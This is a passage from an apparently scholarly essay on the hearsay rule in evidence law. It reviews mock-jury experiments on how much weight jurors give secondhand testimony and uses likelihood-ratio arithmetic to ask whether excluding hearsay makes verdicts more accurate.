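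Suppose the prosecutor knows about the display case that blocked the worker's view. The manager makes a good impression and has no awkward facts to admit. If the law lets the prosecutor choose, he may well call the manager instead of the worker. Nance observes in *Missing Evidence* that parties who gather their own evidence have a strong incentive to filter it. Even jurors who gave the manager's report exactly the weight it deserves would know less than if they had heard the worker. Excluding the report makes the prosecutor call the worker or do without the accusation.

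On the same crude scale, the report is worth 33 points and the worker's live testimony would add another 16. With jurors who weigh evidence perfectly, excluding the report helps if it brings the worker to court in more than about two-thirds of the cases where she would otherwise have stayed away. The true threshold is probably lower, because cross-examining her would also reveal whether she had a clear view.

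The 1980 note questioned whether exclusion changes much when the speaker is available, because the other side can call her. This seems to underestimate the risk of doing so. The defendant's lawyer would be calling his client's accuser without knowing what she will say, and the prosecutor can exploit his reluctance. A better objection is that perfect jurors would notice her absence and draw their own conclusions, so a sensible prosecutor would call her without being forced to. The incentive argument therefore works best if jurors are good at weighing the evidence they hear but tend not to consider what is missing.

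If the worker has died, no rule can bring her to court, and excluding her accusation only deprives the jury of it. Nance's argument therefore supports a narrower rule, under which courts would exclude hearsay when the party offering it could reasonably produce the speaker, and admit it otherwise. The American rules only partly fit this. They admit many kinds of statement even when the speaker could testify, and bar many statements by people who have died. The Irish proposal came closer. It would have admitted hearsay in civil cases, provided that the speaker, if available, came to court for cross-examination.

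Reformers also rely on incentives. *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* describes the loosening of the hearsay rule as one of many reforms that depend on parties to find and sift evidence themselves. Defenders and critics of exclusion thus disagree partly about whether lawyers will produce the best witness when the law lets them offer a substitute.

### Whether judges do better

If jurors need protection from hearsay and judges don't, judges must be better at weighing it. Courts often act as though this is true. The text of the federal rules doesn't generally exempt trials without a jury, but the legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in 2006 that many judges in such trials treat evidence law as "somewhere between only mildly suggestive and largely irrelevant".

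*Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) describes a boating accident case in which a judge sitting without a jury excluded evidence that a defendant had been drinking, on the ground that it was unduly prejudicial. The appeals court vacated the judgment, reasoning that a judge who can recognize an improper inference can also disregard it. But someone who recognizes a bias may still be unable to escape it, and the court had no evidence that judges can.

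Steiner-Dillon's survey of the research suggests that judges have only a small advantage. They are less prone to some errors and may be somewhat less swayed by the outcome they want when they do technical legal reasoning. But they are generally about as susceptible as other people to cognitive illusions and implicit bias, and they have little advantage with complex evidence outside the law. The research covers judgment in general, and judges may have had more practice at the narrower task of weighing secondhand reports. Still, the burden of proof falls on those who claim that judges are special.

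The doubling condition uses expert judgment as its benchmark, but experts may misjudge hearsay too. If they overvalue it, a jury that agrees with them is just as wrong. If they undervalue it, perhaps because they were trained to distrust it, jurors who give it more weight may be closer to the truth. A survey of lawyers can't settle which is the case. Researchers would need statements whose accuracy they could check.

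The favorable treatment of judges is harder to avoid in practice. A judge usually has to learn what a statement says before ruling on whether it is admissible, and in a trial without a jury the same judge then decides the facts. Steiner-Dillon suggests that one judge should rule on admissibility and a second, who never sees the excluded material, should try the case.

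## Whether mock jurors give hearsay less weight than live testimony

Since 1991, researchers have repeatedly found that mock jurors give a secondhand account less weight than the same account from an eyewitness, even when no lawyer points out the difference. But jurors may still discount hearsay by the wrong amount, and one early experiment suggests that they discount it too much.

### The experiments of 1991 and 1992

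Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos published the first experiment in 1991. Their mock jurors read versions of a trial transcript that differed in the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence. The researchers varied the hearsay's strength by changing how confident the relaying witness was and how well the declarant could have observed the crime. Participants said strong or moderate hearsay mattered more to their decisions than weak hearsay or innocuous remarks. But those who read strong hearsay were no more likely to convict than those who read none.

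Landsman and Rakos suggested that jurors might be skeptical of hearsay, but their results give that idea only limited support. Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992) point out in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* that Landsman and Rakos did not test whether participants rated the hearsay differently from the other evidence. Verdicts can also fail to show how much weight jurors gave hearsay, since a juror whose estimate of guilt rises from 40% to 70% because of it has given it a lot of weight but will still acquit.

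*Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (Miene, Park and Borgida, 1992) compared hearsay with eyewitness testimony more directly, using a videotaped trial. Some mock jurors saw only circumstantial evidence. Others saw the same evidence plus a hearsay witness, an eyewitness, or both. The two witnesses gave virtually identical accounts, so any difference in their effects came from the source of the account rather than its content.

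In *Omission Suspicion* (Sevier, 2012), adding the eyewitness nearly doubled the conviction rate, while adding the hearsay witness raised it by only 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. When asked to name the most important evidence in the trial, few participants mentioned the hearsay. Adding the hearsay to the eyewitness's testimony also made no significant difference, which is reasonable because jurors had already heard the same facts from the eyewitness.

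Kovera and colleagues concluded from these results that the mock jurors undervalued the hearsay. This is probably right, but jurors who weighed it correctly could have produced a similar pattern. On the earlier figures for the shop theft, a juror who weighs the evidence correctly would convict after hearing the worker's live testimony if the other evidence has made her at least 50% sure of guilt, but after hearing the manager's report only if it has made her at least about 66% sure. So if nearly all the undecided jurors were between 50% and 66% sure, the live testimony would lead to many convictions and the hearsay to almost none. It would be a coincidence, though, for so many jurors to fall within that range. Asking jurors to rate how probable guilt was would distinguish the two explanations better than verdicts can.

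Kovera and colleagues used ratings of the witnesses themselves. In their study, 162 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota served as mock jurors and judged whether a lawyer had helped a murder defendant invent a defense. To produce realistic testimony, the researchers had graduate students watch two meetings between a lawyer and his client in the film *Anatomy of a Murder*. After a delay, these students described the meetings on video, playing law clerks who had been present. Other graduate students, playing hearsay witnesses, watched those videos and later repeated what they had heard.

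Most of the undergraduates saw one eyewitness and one hearsay witness, and they rated the eyewitnesses higher. The average ratings for eyewitnesses and hearsay witnesses were 5.27 and 4.05 for the quality of the testimony, 5.36 and 4.19 for the accuracy of the witness's memory, and 6.42 and 4.0 for the usefulness of the testimony. The experiment was designed mainly to test whether mock jurors could tell good hearsay from bad, so only about 40 of the 162 students are included in this comparison.

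The hearsay witnesses gave worse testimony, so these gaps don't show how much the students discounted testimony for being secondhand. The three eyewitnesses correctly recalled 30, 20 and 11 events from the meetings. The hearsay witnesses averaged 13 if they testified a day after hearing the account and fewer than 5 if they testified after a week. They invented very little but left a lot out. A student who knew nothing about hearsay might have preferred the eyewitnesses because they reported more.

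The experiment by Miene and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the content the same, but this makes it somewhat less realistic, because real retellings tend to lose detail. In a real trial, jurors might discount a secondhand account once because it is vague and again because it is secondhand. If the retelling caused the vagueness, they would be counting part of the same defect twice.

### Passing one account through several people

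In 2015 Sevier tested whether mock jurors discount an account more when it has passed through more people. He recruited 149 people online to read about a theft from a convenience store. A police officer testified that a man in a blue ski cap had jumped behind the counter and taken about $300. The officer had arrested the defendant two blocks away, wearing a blue ski cap and carrying $400. In one version of the trial, a stock boy who had been restocking shelves a few feet from the thief testified to what he had seen. In the others, the jury heard his account from the store manager, from the owner (who had heard it from the manager), or from the co-owner (who had heard it from the owner). No lawyer cross-examined the person who gave the account, so nothing in the questioning drew attention to the weakness of the evidence.

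Sevier repeated the experiment in 2023 with a similar story. He recruited 200 people and analyzed the answers of the 156 who passed attention and comprehension checks. The table shows the results of both experiments. Participants rated guilt and the strength of the evidence on scales from 1 to 7.

| Who relayed the eyewitness's account | Likelihood of guilt, 2015 | Conviction rate, 2015 | Strength of evidence, 2023 |
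|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the eyewitness testified) | 5.48 | 72% | 4.09 |
| The manager | 4.31 | 57% | 3.23 |
| The owner, from the manager | 3.21 | 45% | 2.88 |
| The owner's partner, from the owner | 2.51 | 21% | 2.15 |

All three measures fall with each retelling. In the 2015 guilt ratings, the first two drops were statistically significant by the usual standard, but the last, from 3.21 to 2.51, fell just short.

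The conviction rates in the table follow from odds that Sevier calculated. He reports that participants who heard no hearsay were "over nine-and-a-half times more likely to convict" than those who heard triple hearsay. That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of conviction are the share of people who convict divided by the share who acquit. They were 72 to 28 (about 2.5) with live testimony and 21 to 79 (about 0.26) with triple hearsay, a ratio of roughly 9.6. In the everyday sense of "more likely", people who heard the eyewitness were about 3.4 times as likely to convict (72% compared with 21%).

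Most hearsay that lawyers try to introduce has passed through one person, so the first two rows matter most. The verdicts in those rows are weak evidence that jurors discount such hearsay. The conviction rate fell from 72% to 57%, but in groups this small, a gap of that size would arise about 15% of the time even if hearsay had no effect on verdicts. The guilt ratings are much better evidence of a discount.

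At the bottom of the table, the average guilt rating fell surprisingly steeply, by more than half, even though the officer's testimony and the money in the defendant's pocket were the same in every version. As Sevier describes the trial, the stock boy's account added little to the officer's, because it said only that he had seen the thief and that the thief wore a blue ski cap. Perhaps participants realized that the officer had not seen the theft either, so that without the stock boy they were hearing nothing firsthand about the thief. Or perhaps calling the co-owner seemed so strange that they began to distrust the prosecution's whole case. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no version left out the second witness. For the same reason, it can't show whether participants gave triple hearsay a little weight, gave it none, or counted it against the side that offered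 it.

The discount had a smaller effect on judgments of guilt in the 2023 experiment than in 2015. Participants who heard live testimony put the likelihood of guilt at 5.42, and those in the three hearsay groups combined put it at 4.85, while the gap in 2015 was about two points. One likely reason is that the later trial included blurry surveillance footage of the theft, whose value as evidence didn't depend on the eyewitness appearing in court. If so, jurors can think much less of an accusation because it is secondhand and still reach nearly the same conclusion about the defendant.

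The replication excluded more than a fifth of the people recruited because they failed the checks, which is a possible weakness. A chain of four people is harder to follow than a single eyewitness, so more people may have failed in the triple-hearsay group, leaving unusually careful readers who would probably discount hearsay more. This could have exaggerated the last drop, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the 2015 participants showed the same decline.

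### When the eyewitness has a good reason to be absent

In those two experiments, the mock jurors had no obvious explanation for the eyewitness's absence. The prosecutor apparently could have called him but called his boss instead. The jurors may therefore have discounted the hearsay partly because they were suspicious of the prosecutor.

In six experiments published in 2012, Sevier found that mock jurors thought about why a party was offering hearsay and discounted it when they had no innocent explanation. They did so whether the hearsay came from the prosecution, a criminal defendant or the plaintiff in a civil case. This weakens the argument that courts must exclude hearsay to make lawyers produce the best witness, since these jurors noticed when that witness was missing.

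In a 2023 experiment, Sevier separated mock jurors' suspicion about why a witness was absent from their tendency to give hearsay less weight. He again used a convenience store theft, but this time a customer had called 911 and identified the defendant. In one version, the customer testified and was cross-examined. In another, the 911 operator testified about the call because the customer had since died of unrelated causes. In a third, the operator testified because the prosecutor expected the customer to be a poor witness and wanted to shield him from questioning.

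On average, participants rated the identification at 5.51 out of 7 when the customer testified and 4.69 when he had died. They gave it even less weight when the prosecutor was shielding him. So participants reacted to the prosecutor's motive, but they also discounted hearsay when nobody was to blame for its use. The evidence for this second effect is modest, because the study divided only 118 people among three groups and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if there were no real difference. But the second effect matters more for the accuracy rationale. Courts often admit calls to the police under exceptions such as the excited utterance exception, and participants discounted this call without any rule telling them to.

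### Whether the discount is large enough

Jurors who give hearsay less weight than live testimony may still overvalue it, because they may overvalue live testimony too. Kovera and colleagues cite research showing that people are too willing to believe eyewitnesses and pay little attention to conditions that make an identification less reliable, such as a robber's disguise. If jurors would trust a worker far too much when she testifies that she saw a man steal a watch, they could discount a manager's report of her words and still give it too much weight.

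In the shop theft example, excluding the manager's report reduces error only if the report would take jurors from 20% to above 86%, which means they must give it a likelihood ratio of about 25 instead of the 4.6 it deserves. If they correctly gave the report half the weight of the worker's own testimony because it is secondhand, they would have to give her testimony a ratio of about 50, more than five times what it deserves, and go from 20% to about 92% on her word alone. Some jurors may trust a confident eyewitness that much, but their main mistake would then be overvaluing eyewitness testimony, which the hearsay rule encourages lawyers to present.

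The more times a statement has been retold, the less jurors have to overvalue it before excluding it would help. After three retellings, the correct figure is 37%, and exclusion would help if jurors ended up above about 55%. However, Sevier's participants discounted hearsay most heavily when the chain was that long.

### Psychological distance as an explanation

Sevier complained in 2015 that researchers had documented that jurors discount hearsay but had no theory to explain why. He proposed that jurors do this because hearsay is psychologically distant from them. His proposal draws on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who argue that people think about things more abstractly the farther away they are in space or time, the more socially distant they are, or the less likely they are to happen. For example, someone might think of the can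 in front of her as a Diet Coke, but think of one she may have at a party next year as just a drink.

Hearsay is distant in several of these ways. The declarant spoke in the past, somewhere outside the courtroom, and the jury hears the words from someone else. Sevier therefore expects jurors to remember the statement in abstract terms that preserve its most important features, including its weaknesses.

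That explains only how jurors come to think of the weaknesses. To explain why they act on them, Sevier turns to research on goals that people pursue without noticing. In one experiment, John Bargh and colleagues asked participants to judge a man in a videotaped job interview. Another man kept interrupting, either politely or rudely, and the researchers later asked participants how much they liked him. Participants who thought the job was waiting tables liked him better when he was polite, while those who thought it was crime reporting, which they associated with aggression, liked him better when he was rude. They had apparently applied the standard for the job to somebody who wasn't applying for it. By analogy, Sevier suggests, jurors who are busy judging the witness in front of them will automatically judge the absent declarant as well.

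The explanation has problems at both steps. Abstract thinking leaves out details, and a statement's weaknesses are often details, such as a display case that blocked the speaker's view. Trope and Liberman themselves describe abstract representations as simpler, less ambiguous and more coherent than concrete ones. A juror who reduced a hesitant, ambiguous remark to "she saw him take it" would overvalue it. The theory could therefore have explained the opposite result about equally well.

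The second step relies on a research tradition that has replicated poorly. Its best-known studies are on priming, which means exposing people to a cue that affects their later behavior without their realizing it. In one experiment, people primed with ideas about old age reportedly walked more slowly to the door. Sevier concedes in a footnote that researchers have had difficulty replicating the classic priming experiments. That doesn't prove the job interview result is wrong, but it weakens the support for this step.

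In the other experiment in Sevier's 2015 article, participants said they felt closer to the witness who testified than to the absent declarant. The theory requires this difference in felt distance, but the result does not show that distance caused the discount.

A simpler explanation is that people know from experience that stories change as they are passed along. Critics of the hearsay rule have long argued that jurors get plenty of practice judging secondhand reports in daily life. An experiment could test between the two explanations by making testimony more distant without adding a retelling. For example, an eyewitness might testify by video from another continent about something that happened twenty years ago in a foreign city. If distance itself makes jurors skeptical, they should discount her testimony even when the researchers control for ordinary doubts about her memory. If experience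 with garbled stories explains the discount, jurors should mostly believe her unless someone else relays her account.

The accuracy rationale for excluding hearsay depends on whether jurors discount it, so the case against exclusion doesn't depend on whether psychologists have correctly explained why they do.

### How far mock trials resemble real ones

The usual objection to all these experiments is that the participants were not jurors. Some were students earning course credit or four dollars. Sevier's participants in 2023 earned $1.25 for reading about a theft on a screen and giving their opinions individually.

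The objection to using students as mock jurors is the easiest to answer, because older people gave similar results. Participants in Sevier's retelling experiments averaged about 33 years old in 2015 and about 41 in 2023, and more than a quarter of the earlier group had received a summons for jury duty. They weren't typical jurors either, since 80% of the 2023 group had at least a bachelor's degree, roughly double the share among American adults. But researchers have now found that both students watching videos and adults reading summaries discount hearsay, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one group's peculiarities. Kovera and colleagues also mention a study in which actual jurors had the same trouble as mock jurors in telling good eyewitness testimony from bad. That is reassuring about mock jurors in general, although it concerns a different task.

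Short written summaries are a more serious problem. When a trial takes up a few pages, readers can hardly miss that the eyewitness never appeared. After two weeks of testimony, a juror may remember the accusation and forget that it came secondhand. Sevier's 2015 participants also had to answer questions about the evidence correctly before continuing, which no court requires of its jurors. Experiments with written trials may therefore overstate how well real jurors would do, which makes the large difference that Miene and colleagues found with a videotaped trial valuable.

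Other differences probably make real jurors more skeptical of hearsay than mock jurors. In Sevier's 2015 retelling experiment, the defense lawyer didn't question the manager who relayed the statement. A real lawyer would probably make the manager admit that he hadn't seen the theft.

Deliberation could make jurors give hearsay more weight or less. If most jurors have already discounted the hearsay, one of them is likely to remind anyone who has forgotten where the accusation came from. But a forceful juror who believes it could persuade the others. It is hard to say which happens more often without experiments that compare jurors' verdicts before and after they discuss hearsay.

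Participants might also guess what result a researcher is looking for and try to produce it. This is less likely when each person sees only one version of the trial, as in Sevier's retelling experiments, because someone who reads the manager's testimony doesn't know that others are reading the eyewitness's. It is more likely in the comparison by Kovera and colleagues, where students rated both kinds of witness and could easily see the contrast.

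These objections cast more doubt on the size of the discount than on its existence. People who distrust a secondhand story when they read it at home are unlikely to treat it as firsthand in a jury box. Anyone who rejects mock trials as evidence still needs another reason to believe that jurors overvalue hearsay. Sevier notes that the drafters of the federal rules weighed several ways of handling hearsay without discussing any empirical research. They were writing in 1972, though, about two decades before the first of these experiments.

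### Reports of what the defendant said

Mock jurors in the experiments usually judged a bystander's account of a crime. The experiments mostly leave out another very common kind of secondhand evidence, which is testimony about what defendants and their associates said or were told, as when a police officer testifies that the defendant admitted a theft. *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (Duke, Lee and Pager, 2007) is mainly about this kind of evidence. It argues that jurors are more likely to believe testimony about conversations than testimony from eyewitnesses, even though testimony about conversations is more likely to be inaccurate. Because the evidence differs, this claim does not necessarily contradict the results above.

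Jurors could reasonably treat an officer's report of a confession differently from a bystander's secondhand account. Most people assume that nobody confesses to a crime he didn't commit, so jurors may see little reason to doubt the confession itself. The main question is then whether the officer heard and remembered it correctly, or made it up. Duke and colleagues acknowledge that very little research has looked at testimony about conversations, so their claim that jurors believe it too readily is less well supported than the finding that jurors discount a bystander's secondhand account.

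If they are right, the problem is large, because they estimate that such testimony appears in almost all criminal trials, whereas a survey of state prosecutors found eyewitness testimony to be central in only 3% of felony trials. But the hearsay rule does little about it, because a defendant's own words fall under the exemption for an opposing party's statements. The prosecution can therefore use them no matter how readily jurors believe them.

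## Whether jurors notice that an absent speaker is unreliable

Jurors could discount hearsay by the right amount on average and still misjudge individual statements badly. In the shop theft example, a typical accusation that reaches the jury through the manager has a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and should raise a juror's estimate of guilt from 20% to 53%. If a display case completely blocked the worker's view and she was only guessing, her accusation is worthless and the estimate should stay at 20%. If she had a clear view and is right 98% of the time, the manager's report has a ratio of about 7.6 and the estimate should rise to 66%. A juror who treats every such report as typical will reach 53% each time, which is 33 points too high for the guess and 13 points too low for the good observation.

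Excluding a statement reduces error if jurors would give it more than twice its true weight. The guess has a true weight of zero, so any weight this juror gave it would pass that threshold, and excluding it would reduce her error. But exclusion would also remove the good observation, leaving her 46 points too low.

To do better than a flat discount, jurors need sensitivity, which means giving more weight to reliable statements than to unreliable ones. They have to learn about a statement's weakness and then allow for it. If only the manager testifies and he doesn't know about the display case, jurors can't allow for it. Some experiments on sensitivity are easy to misread because they give jurors a reason to doubt the speaker and test only whether jurors use it.

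### Whether students could spot poor hearsay

Kovera and colleagues did not tell their mock jurors which witnesses were unreliable. Their three eyewitnesses described the filmed meetings after one day, two days and one week, and some remembered far more than others. Six hearsay witnesses relayed these accounts, two for each eyewitness, one after a day and the other after a week. Of the 162 students, 130 saw one hearsay witness and an eyewitness whose account that hearsay witness had not heard.

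The students gave higher ratings to hearsay witnesses who had waited a day than to those who had waited a week. The average ratings were 4.62 and 3.07 for the quality of the testimony, 4.69 and 3.54 for the accuracy of the witness's memory, and 4.78 and 3.43 for the usefulness of the testimony. Kovera and colleagues concluded that jurors can tell accurate hearsay from inaccurate hearsay, and that this gives some support to letting them hear it.

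The result supports a narrower conclusion. The witnesses who waited a week remembered much less, so students could see that these witnesses had little to say even without knowing about the delay. The witnesses were also in court, while defenders of the hearsay rule worry mainly about the absent declarant.

The students showed no sign of noticing how accurate the declarant had been. The paper lists no significant effect of the eyewitness on how they rated the quality or accuracy of the hearsay. It is unclear whether this refers to the declarant or to the other eyewitness, whom the students watched, and the structure of the analysis suggests the latter. The average quality ratings for the six hearsay witnesses are easier to interpret:

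| Events the declarant recalled | Hearsay witness waited a day | Hearsay witness waited a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.76 | 2.69 |
| 20 | 3.97 | 2.19 |
| 11 | 5.13 | 4.38 |

In both columns, students gave the highest rating to the hearsay from the least accurate declarant. If they had been sensitive to the declarant's accuracy, the ratings would have fallen from the top of each column to the bottom. The difference between the top and bottom ratings in the second column was statistically significant.

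The hearsay from the least accurate declarant may have been no worse than the rest by the time it reached the students if the witnesses had waited a week, but not if they had waited only a day. The least accurate declarant recalled only 11 events, so the witness who repeated that account a day later could hardly have got more than 11 right. The three one-day witnesses averaged 13, so the other two must have averaged at least 14, yet students rated neither of them higher.

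Only one person played each part, so a confident manner could explain any single rating, and the ratings are not enough to conclude that students preferred bad sources. The experiment also provides no evidence that they recognized such sources. Its main conclusion should be that mock jurors could tell when the relaying witness remembered little, though this had no significant effect on their verdicts.

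This finding gives little support to people who want to exclude hearsay. The students were also unable to tell the eyewitnesses apart, although one recalled almost three times as many events as another. The students might have made the same mistake if the declarant had testified in person. Cross-examination might have exposed the gaps, but no lawyer questioned any of the witnesses. Kovera and colleagues suggest that jurors may examine hearsay more closely because they distrust it. A simpler explanation is that an account with fewer than 5 correct events is more obviously incomplete than one with 11.

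Students had some sense that they were missing information about hearsay witnesses. On a nine-point scale, they rated the information they had for judging a witness's credibility, accuracy and honesty at 4.19 for eyewitnesses and 3.47 for hearsay witnesses. That sense might lead a juror to discount hearsay in general, but it wouldn't help her identify which statements to discount most.

### When the trial reveals the speaker's flaws

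In one of his 2015 experiments, Sevier gave mock jurors the information they would need. He recruited 687 people online to read about the theft of three CDs from a music store. Police had arrested the defendant, who was wearing a red cap, but found the CDs on his friends, who were wearing green hats. A bystander testified that the store manager had shouted, "I saw the one in the red hat steal the CDs!" The manager, the declarant, never testified.

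For most participants, the defense lawyer then cross-examined the bystander. The answers revealed a flaw in the bystander, in the manager or in both. Each participant read about only one of the four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Flaw in the bystander | Flaw in the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Was listening to heavy metal through earbuds when the manager shouted | Had left his glasses on the counter |
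| Memory | Had misremembered a major detail of the crime | Was unsure whether two or three CDs were missing |
| Insincerity | Disliked the defendant and had argued with him | Shouted that he had always hated the kid in the red hat |
| Ambiguity | Was Swedish and sometimes mixed up English color words | Had a foreign accent and kept correcting "green" to "red" |

Participants rated the likelihood of guilt on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.45 if they learned of no flaw, 3.88 if the manager had a flaw, 3.64 if the bystander had one, and 3.13 if both did. Sevier reasoned that if jurors overlook the weaknesses of absent speakers, only the bystander's flaws should have lowered the ratings. Since the manager's flaws lowered them too, he concluded that jurors scrutinize absent speakers as well as the witnesses in front of them.

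The experiment is a weak test of whether jurors notice that an absent speaker is unreliable. Critics of hearsay usually object that nobody can ask the manager whether he was wearing his glasses. Here the bystander supplied the answer, and participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the evidence. People believed the accuser less when they learned that he may not have seen properly, which is reassuring, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have wondered about his eyesight if nobody had brought it up.

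Such facts sometimes come out in real trials. Rule 806 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party attack an absent declarant's credibility with any evidence that would have been admissible if the declarant had testified. The result is therefore most relevant when the other side has investigated the declarant and found such evidence.

Another problem is that people in the no-flaw group read no cross-examination. The drop from 4.45 to 3.88 may therefore come partly from seeing a defense lawyer challenge the prosecution's witness, whatever the answers were. A better comparison group would have read a cross-examination that turned up nothing. The results do allow a comparison between two groups that both read a cross-examination. People who learned only of the bystander's flaw gave an average rating of 3.64, and those who also learned of the manager's flaw gave 3.13, a gap too large to put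 down to chance. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people take a declarant's flaws into account.

Sevier went further and wrote that participants detected the manager's flaws just as often as the bystander's. His evidence is that the difference between 3.88 and 3.64 was not statistically significant, but this does not show that there was no difference. If each group had roughly 200 people, the results are compatible with a true difference of between about zero and half a point. If it were half a point, a flaw in the manager would have had less than half the effect of a flaw in the bystander.

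Equal treatment would not necessarily be correct either, because nobody measured how serious each flaw was. Missing glasses might make an identification nearly worthless, while doubt about whether the thief took two CDs or three has little bearing on who he was. Yet the type of flaw made no significant difference to the ratings. The flaws may have been about equally damaging overall, or participants may have reacted to hearing something bad about a witness without considering how much it mattered.

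Another result, which Sevier treats as minor, suggests that jurors overlook unreliability. Some participants read a version in which the manager did not shout but, after time to reflect, calmly said he believed that the man in the red hat may have stolen CDs. Sevier included this version because courts would usually exclude the calm remark but admit the shout as an excited utterance. The calm remark was also weaker evidence on its face, since the manager said only what he believed may have happened and did not claim to have seen it. Participants' ratings of guilt were nearly the same for both versions. Unless the rest of the trial masked the effect of the difference, they seem to have missed a weakness in the statement itself.

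Finally, every participant received the manager's statement as hearsay. Nobody read a version in which he testified and admitted under questioning that he had left his glasses on the counter, so the experiment can't show whether jurors allow for a flaw in an absent speaker as much as they would for the same flaw in a witness they had watched.

### What jurors infer from a speaker's absence

A speaker's absence can itself suggest that she is unreliable. If a prosecutor could have called a worker but called her manager instead, the worker may have been a poor witness. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), an antitrust case. The film distributors accused of conspiracy called middle managers as witnesses instead of the senior officers who had negotiated the contracts. The Court took this as evidence that the officers' testimony would have hurt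 the distributors.

In the main experiment of his 2012 article, Sevier tested whether mock jurors draw the same inference. He had 120 volunteers read about a man on trial for robbing a convenience store and shooting the clerk. Someone had called 911 and named the robber. In some versions, the caller had died of an unrelated illness before the trial. In others, the prosecutor did not have him testify because he might do badly under cross-examination. The rest gave no reason for his absence. The jury heard either a tape of the call or the 911 operator's recollection of it. The table gives the average ratings of guilt, from 1 to 7.

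| Why the caller did not testify | Jury heard the tape | Jury heard the operator's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| He had died | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| No reason given | 4.39 | 3.67 |
| The prosecutor was shielding him | 3.75 | 2.67 |

When the caller testified in person, the average was 5.22. Participants clearly held the caller's absence against the prosecution if the prosecutor was shielding him. They were also suspicious when they had no explanation for it, and most wrote that his failure to testify concerned them. So they noticed his absence without a lawyer pointing it out.

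When the caller had died, however, the average across both kinds of evidence was 5.19, almost the same as when he testified. These participants also found the tape no more convincing than the operator's recollection, even though a tape preserves the caller's exact words and an operator who fields many calls may have forgotten or altered some of them. The operator's recollection was less convincing than the tape only when the caller's absence looked suspicious. Each figure in the table comes from about 18 people, so small differences mean little. But the pattern suggests that distrust of the prosecutor made people examine the evidence more closely, and that without this distrust they missed a fairly obvious weakness.

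In Sevier's 2023 experiment, which used a similar 911 call, the average rating of the identification fell from 5.51 to 4.69 when the caller had died, and to 3.83 when the prosecutor was shielding him. The caller's death alone lowered the rating, and the prosecutor's motive lowered it further by about the same amount. In 2012, nearly all of the loss had come from the motive.

The two studies may disagree partly because they asked somewhat different questions. Both differences in the 2023 study also became only marginally significant when Sevier corrected for making more than one comparison. Together, the studies are good evidence that a suspicious absence makes people discount hearsay, but it is still uncertain how much people discount it when the absence is innocent.

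In these experiments, participants learned what the prosecutor was thinking, which a real jury would rarely know. Sevier used subtler hints in a follow-up to the 2012 experiment. In one version, a police officer mentioned in passing during cross-examination that the caller had died. In another, she said she had spoken to the caller that morning and that he lived and worked nearby. The defense lawyer asked whether he planned to testify, the prosecutor objected, and the lawyer withdrew the question. The average guilt rating was 4.78 in the first version and 2.33 in the second, so participants could work out the prosecutor's motive for themselves.

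Sevier found a similar effect in a civil case about a company that had allegedly designed its knife to look like another company's. The plaintiff produced a letter from a wholesaler asking whether the knife was the plaintiff's. When the letter's author had died, 18 of 23 mock jurors found the defendant liable, compared with 6 of 23 when the plaintiff had kept him away for fear that he would be a poor witness.

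Sevier argues that a lawyer's motive for using a letter or tape gives jurors information even though the words are the same, because a lawyer who avoids calling the best witness probably knows of a weakness. In the earlier shop example, half the workers had a clear view, and the other half had a poor view and were right only 82% of the time. Suppose that the prosecutor calls every available worker who had a clear view. If the worker is available and the prosecutor calls only the manager, the worker must have had a poor view. The likelihood ratio of the manager's report then falls from 4.6 to 3.1, and the estimate of guilt should be 44% instead of 53%. If the worker has died, her absence is not evidence about her view, and the estimate should stay at 53%.

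On these assumptions, suspicious jurors should give the report less weight, but still some, because even a worker with a poor view is right more often than not. In the 2012 experiment, the prosecutor's motive lowered ratings of guilt from 5.39 to 2.67 when the operator testified. That may be an overreaction. Jurors might be punishing the prosecutor for a shabby tactic, which would make their verdicts less accurate. When Sevier asked participants in another follow-up why they discounted the evidence, they mentioned its untrustworthiness about six times as often as punishment. Punishment is therefore less likely to be the main motive, although people don't always know or admit why they reached a judgment.

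In the same follow-up, Sevier tried to show that participants were reacting to the prosecutor's choice and not to doubts about the caller. He gave the caller a criminal conviction in both versions so that neither would seem more credible at the start. Participants rated the use of hearsay as much more appropriate when the caller had died (5.28, versus 3.01 when he was alive). But those ratings measure approval of the prosecutor's decision, not belief in the evidence. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a good reason to care about the prosecutor's choice is that it casts doubt on the caller.

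A speaker's absence can help jurors judge her reliability only when somebody had a choice about it. If the worker has died, her absence doesn't suggest that the display case was in her way. The exceptions in Rule 804 apply only to unavailable declarants, so jurors in those cases usually won't have this clue.

### The missing benchmark

All of these experiments compare one group's reactions with another's rather than with what the evidence was worth. Sevier (2016), in *Popularizing Hearsay*, raises this problem with hearsay research, including his own. To show that jurors weigh hearsay rationally, researchers would have to show that jurors discount it by the correct amount, which scholars have no agreed way to measure. He concludes that it may be impossible to test whether the hearsay rule makes verdicts more accurate.

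His example is the experiment in which an eyewitness's account of a theft passed through up to three people. The average guilt rating fell by 1.17 with the first retelling, 1.10 with the second and 0.70 with the third. If each retelling reverses the message 10% of the time, the correct estimate in the shop theft example falls by 16 points, then 9, then 7. A careful juror's discounts would then shrink too, so the smaller last drop does not show that participants became careless. The correct pattern depends on the error rate, and nobody has measured how often store managers and owners garble such stories. Even if researchers knew the error rate, they could not calculate exactly what the ratings should have been, because a rating on a seven-point scale is not a probability.

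Some people believe that jurors overvalue hearsay, and others believe that jurors handle it well. Neither side can show that it is right, because neither can establish how much weight jurors should give hearsay.

Tests of sensitivity partly avoid the problem, because researchers need to know only which of two statements is better, not by how much. Kovera and colleagues had the film, so they could count the events that each witness got right. But jurors can rank statements correctly and still overvalue all of them. Suppose a juror is 20% confident in a claim, and a good observation would raise her confidence to 90% and a guess would raise it to 80%. She has ranked the two correctly, but the guess should have left her at 20%.

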